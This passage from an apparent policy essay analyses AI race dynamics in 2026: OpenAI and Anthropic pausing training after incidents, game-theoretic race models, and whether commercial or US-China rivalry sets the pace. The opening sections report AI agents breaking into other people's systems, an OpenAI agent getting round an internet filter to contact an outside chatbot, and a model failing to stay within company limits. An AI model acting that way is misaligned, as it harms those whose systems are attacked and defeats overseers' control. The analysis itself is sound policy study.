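Both companies then slowed part of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

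OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got round an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and suspended other training and tool use by its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the company's limits in internal tests.

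If the race were as fierce as the simplest model assumes, neither company should have stopped while the other was so close. Several things could explain why they did:

- A company whose agents attack someone may face lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. It bears much of the cost itself, even if its competitor is unharmed.
- Customers have little use for an agent that ignores its instructions, so some safety work also makes a better product.
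- Both companies had accidents in the same summer. Each could slow down with less fear that the other would race ahead.
- OpenAI and Anthropic may not regard each other's success as a disaster, in which case enmity between them is well below 1.

The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't always overcome caution, but weaker evidence that companies will stay cautious when they have more to lose by it. The summer pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the companies' work. Four days after the delay to its largest run ended, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, and it went ahead with a restricted release. The companies also acted after their agents had already broken into other people's systems. A developer that responds well to small accidents could still be unprepared for one too large to recover from.

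The accidents also show that the original model is unrealistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic caused theirs during tests, long before anyone had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined races in which the loser's work is dangerous too, and found that both sides then take fewer precautions. Each side has less reason to take them because its own caution removes only part of the danger. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation between rivals.

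Amodei's call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), can also be read either way. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Both companies could do this without slowing down much. The other two proposals, which might make a company lose its position, depend on what others do, as the models would predict.

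### Companies or countries

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, and their most immediate competitors are each other. This makes it hard to tell how much of the pace of AI development comes from rivalry with China.

The formula allows a rough comparison of the two races. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could finish a model a year sooner by abandoning every precaution. A one-year lead then counts as 1, the seven-month American lead over China as about 0.58, and a one-month lead of one American company over another as about 0.08. At enmity 1, the leader's safety level would equal its lead. The commercial race would be as safe as the international one only if enmity between the companies were one seventh of enmity between the countries.

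Hostility between companies may well be that low. A company that loses customers can still make money, and its managers can join a competitor, while a government may fear for the survival of the state. But the arithmetic shows why commercial competition could be more dangerous than rivalry between states, even though companies are much less hostile to each other than governments are.

Several kinds of evidence could help to separate them:

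| Evidence | If commercial competition sets the pace | If rivalry with China sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to release dates | They mostly follow launches by other American companies | They mostly follow Chinese advances |
| Company records of decisions to shorten testing | They mention customers, investors and competitors | They mention China or requests from the government |
| Tighter limits on China's access to chips | American developers keep going at much the same speed | American developers can afford to slow down |
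| Equal rules for all American developers | Companies slow down together | Companies or the government resist for fear of China |

The November restrictions on China's remote access to chips may become a useful test of whether competition with China speeds up American AI development. If the restrictions widen the American lead and American companies slow down or test their models for longer, that would support the view that it does. If nothing changes, commercial competition is the better explanation. The result will be hard to interpret, because companies may also slow down after accidents or when they run short of money.

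Company records would be more direct evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. Public statements are a poor substitute, since a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to talk about China whatever its managers say in private. Rendall and colleagues quote an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The quote shows which argument he thought would persuade people in Washington, but not why Meta releases its models when it does.

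The evidence so far suggests that commercial competition sets the pace of American AI development more than rivalry with China does, and that the rivalry mainly discourages Washington from slowing it. Companies supply most of the money and choose their own release dates. The government referred to the race with China most clearly in May, when Trump cancelled the signing of his AI order. The cancellation affected a proposed check on the companies, not their research budgets.

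The two kinds of competition also reinforce each other. The equal testing that Amodei wants would remove much of the commercial pressure to cut corners. But a president who fears that China will catch up has a reason to refuse it, and that pressure would then remain. Rivalry with China could therefore make American companies less careful even if their managers don't consider China when setting release dates.
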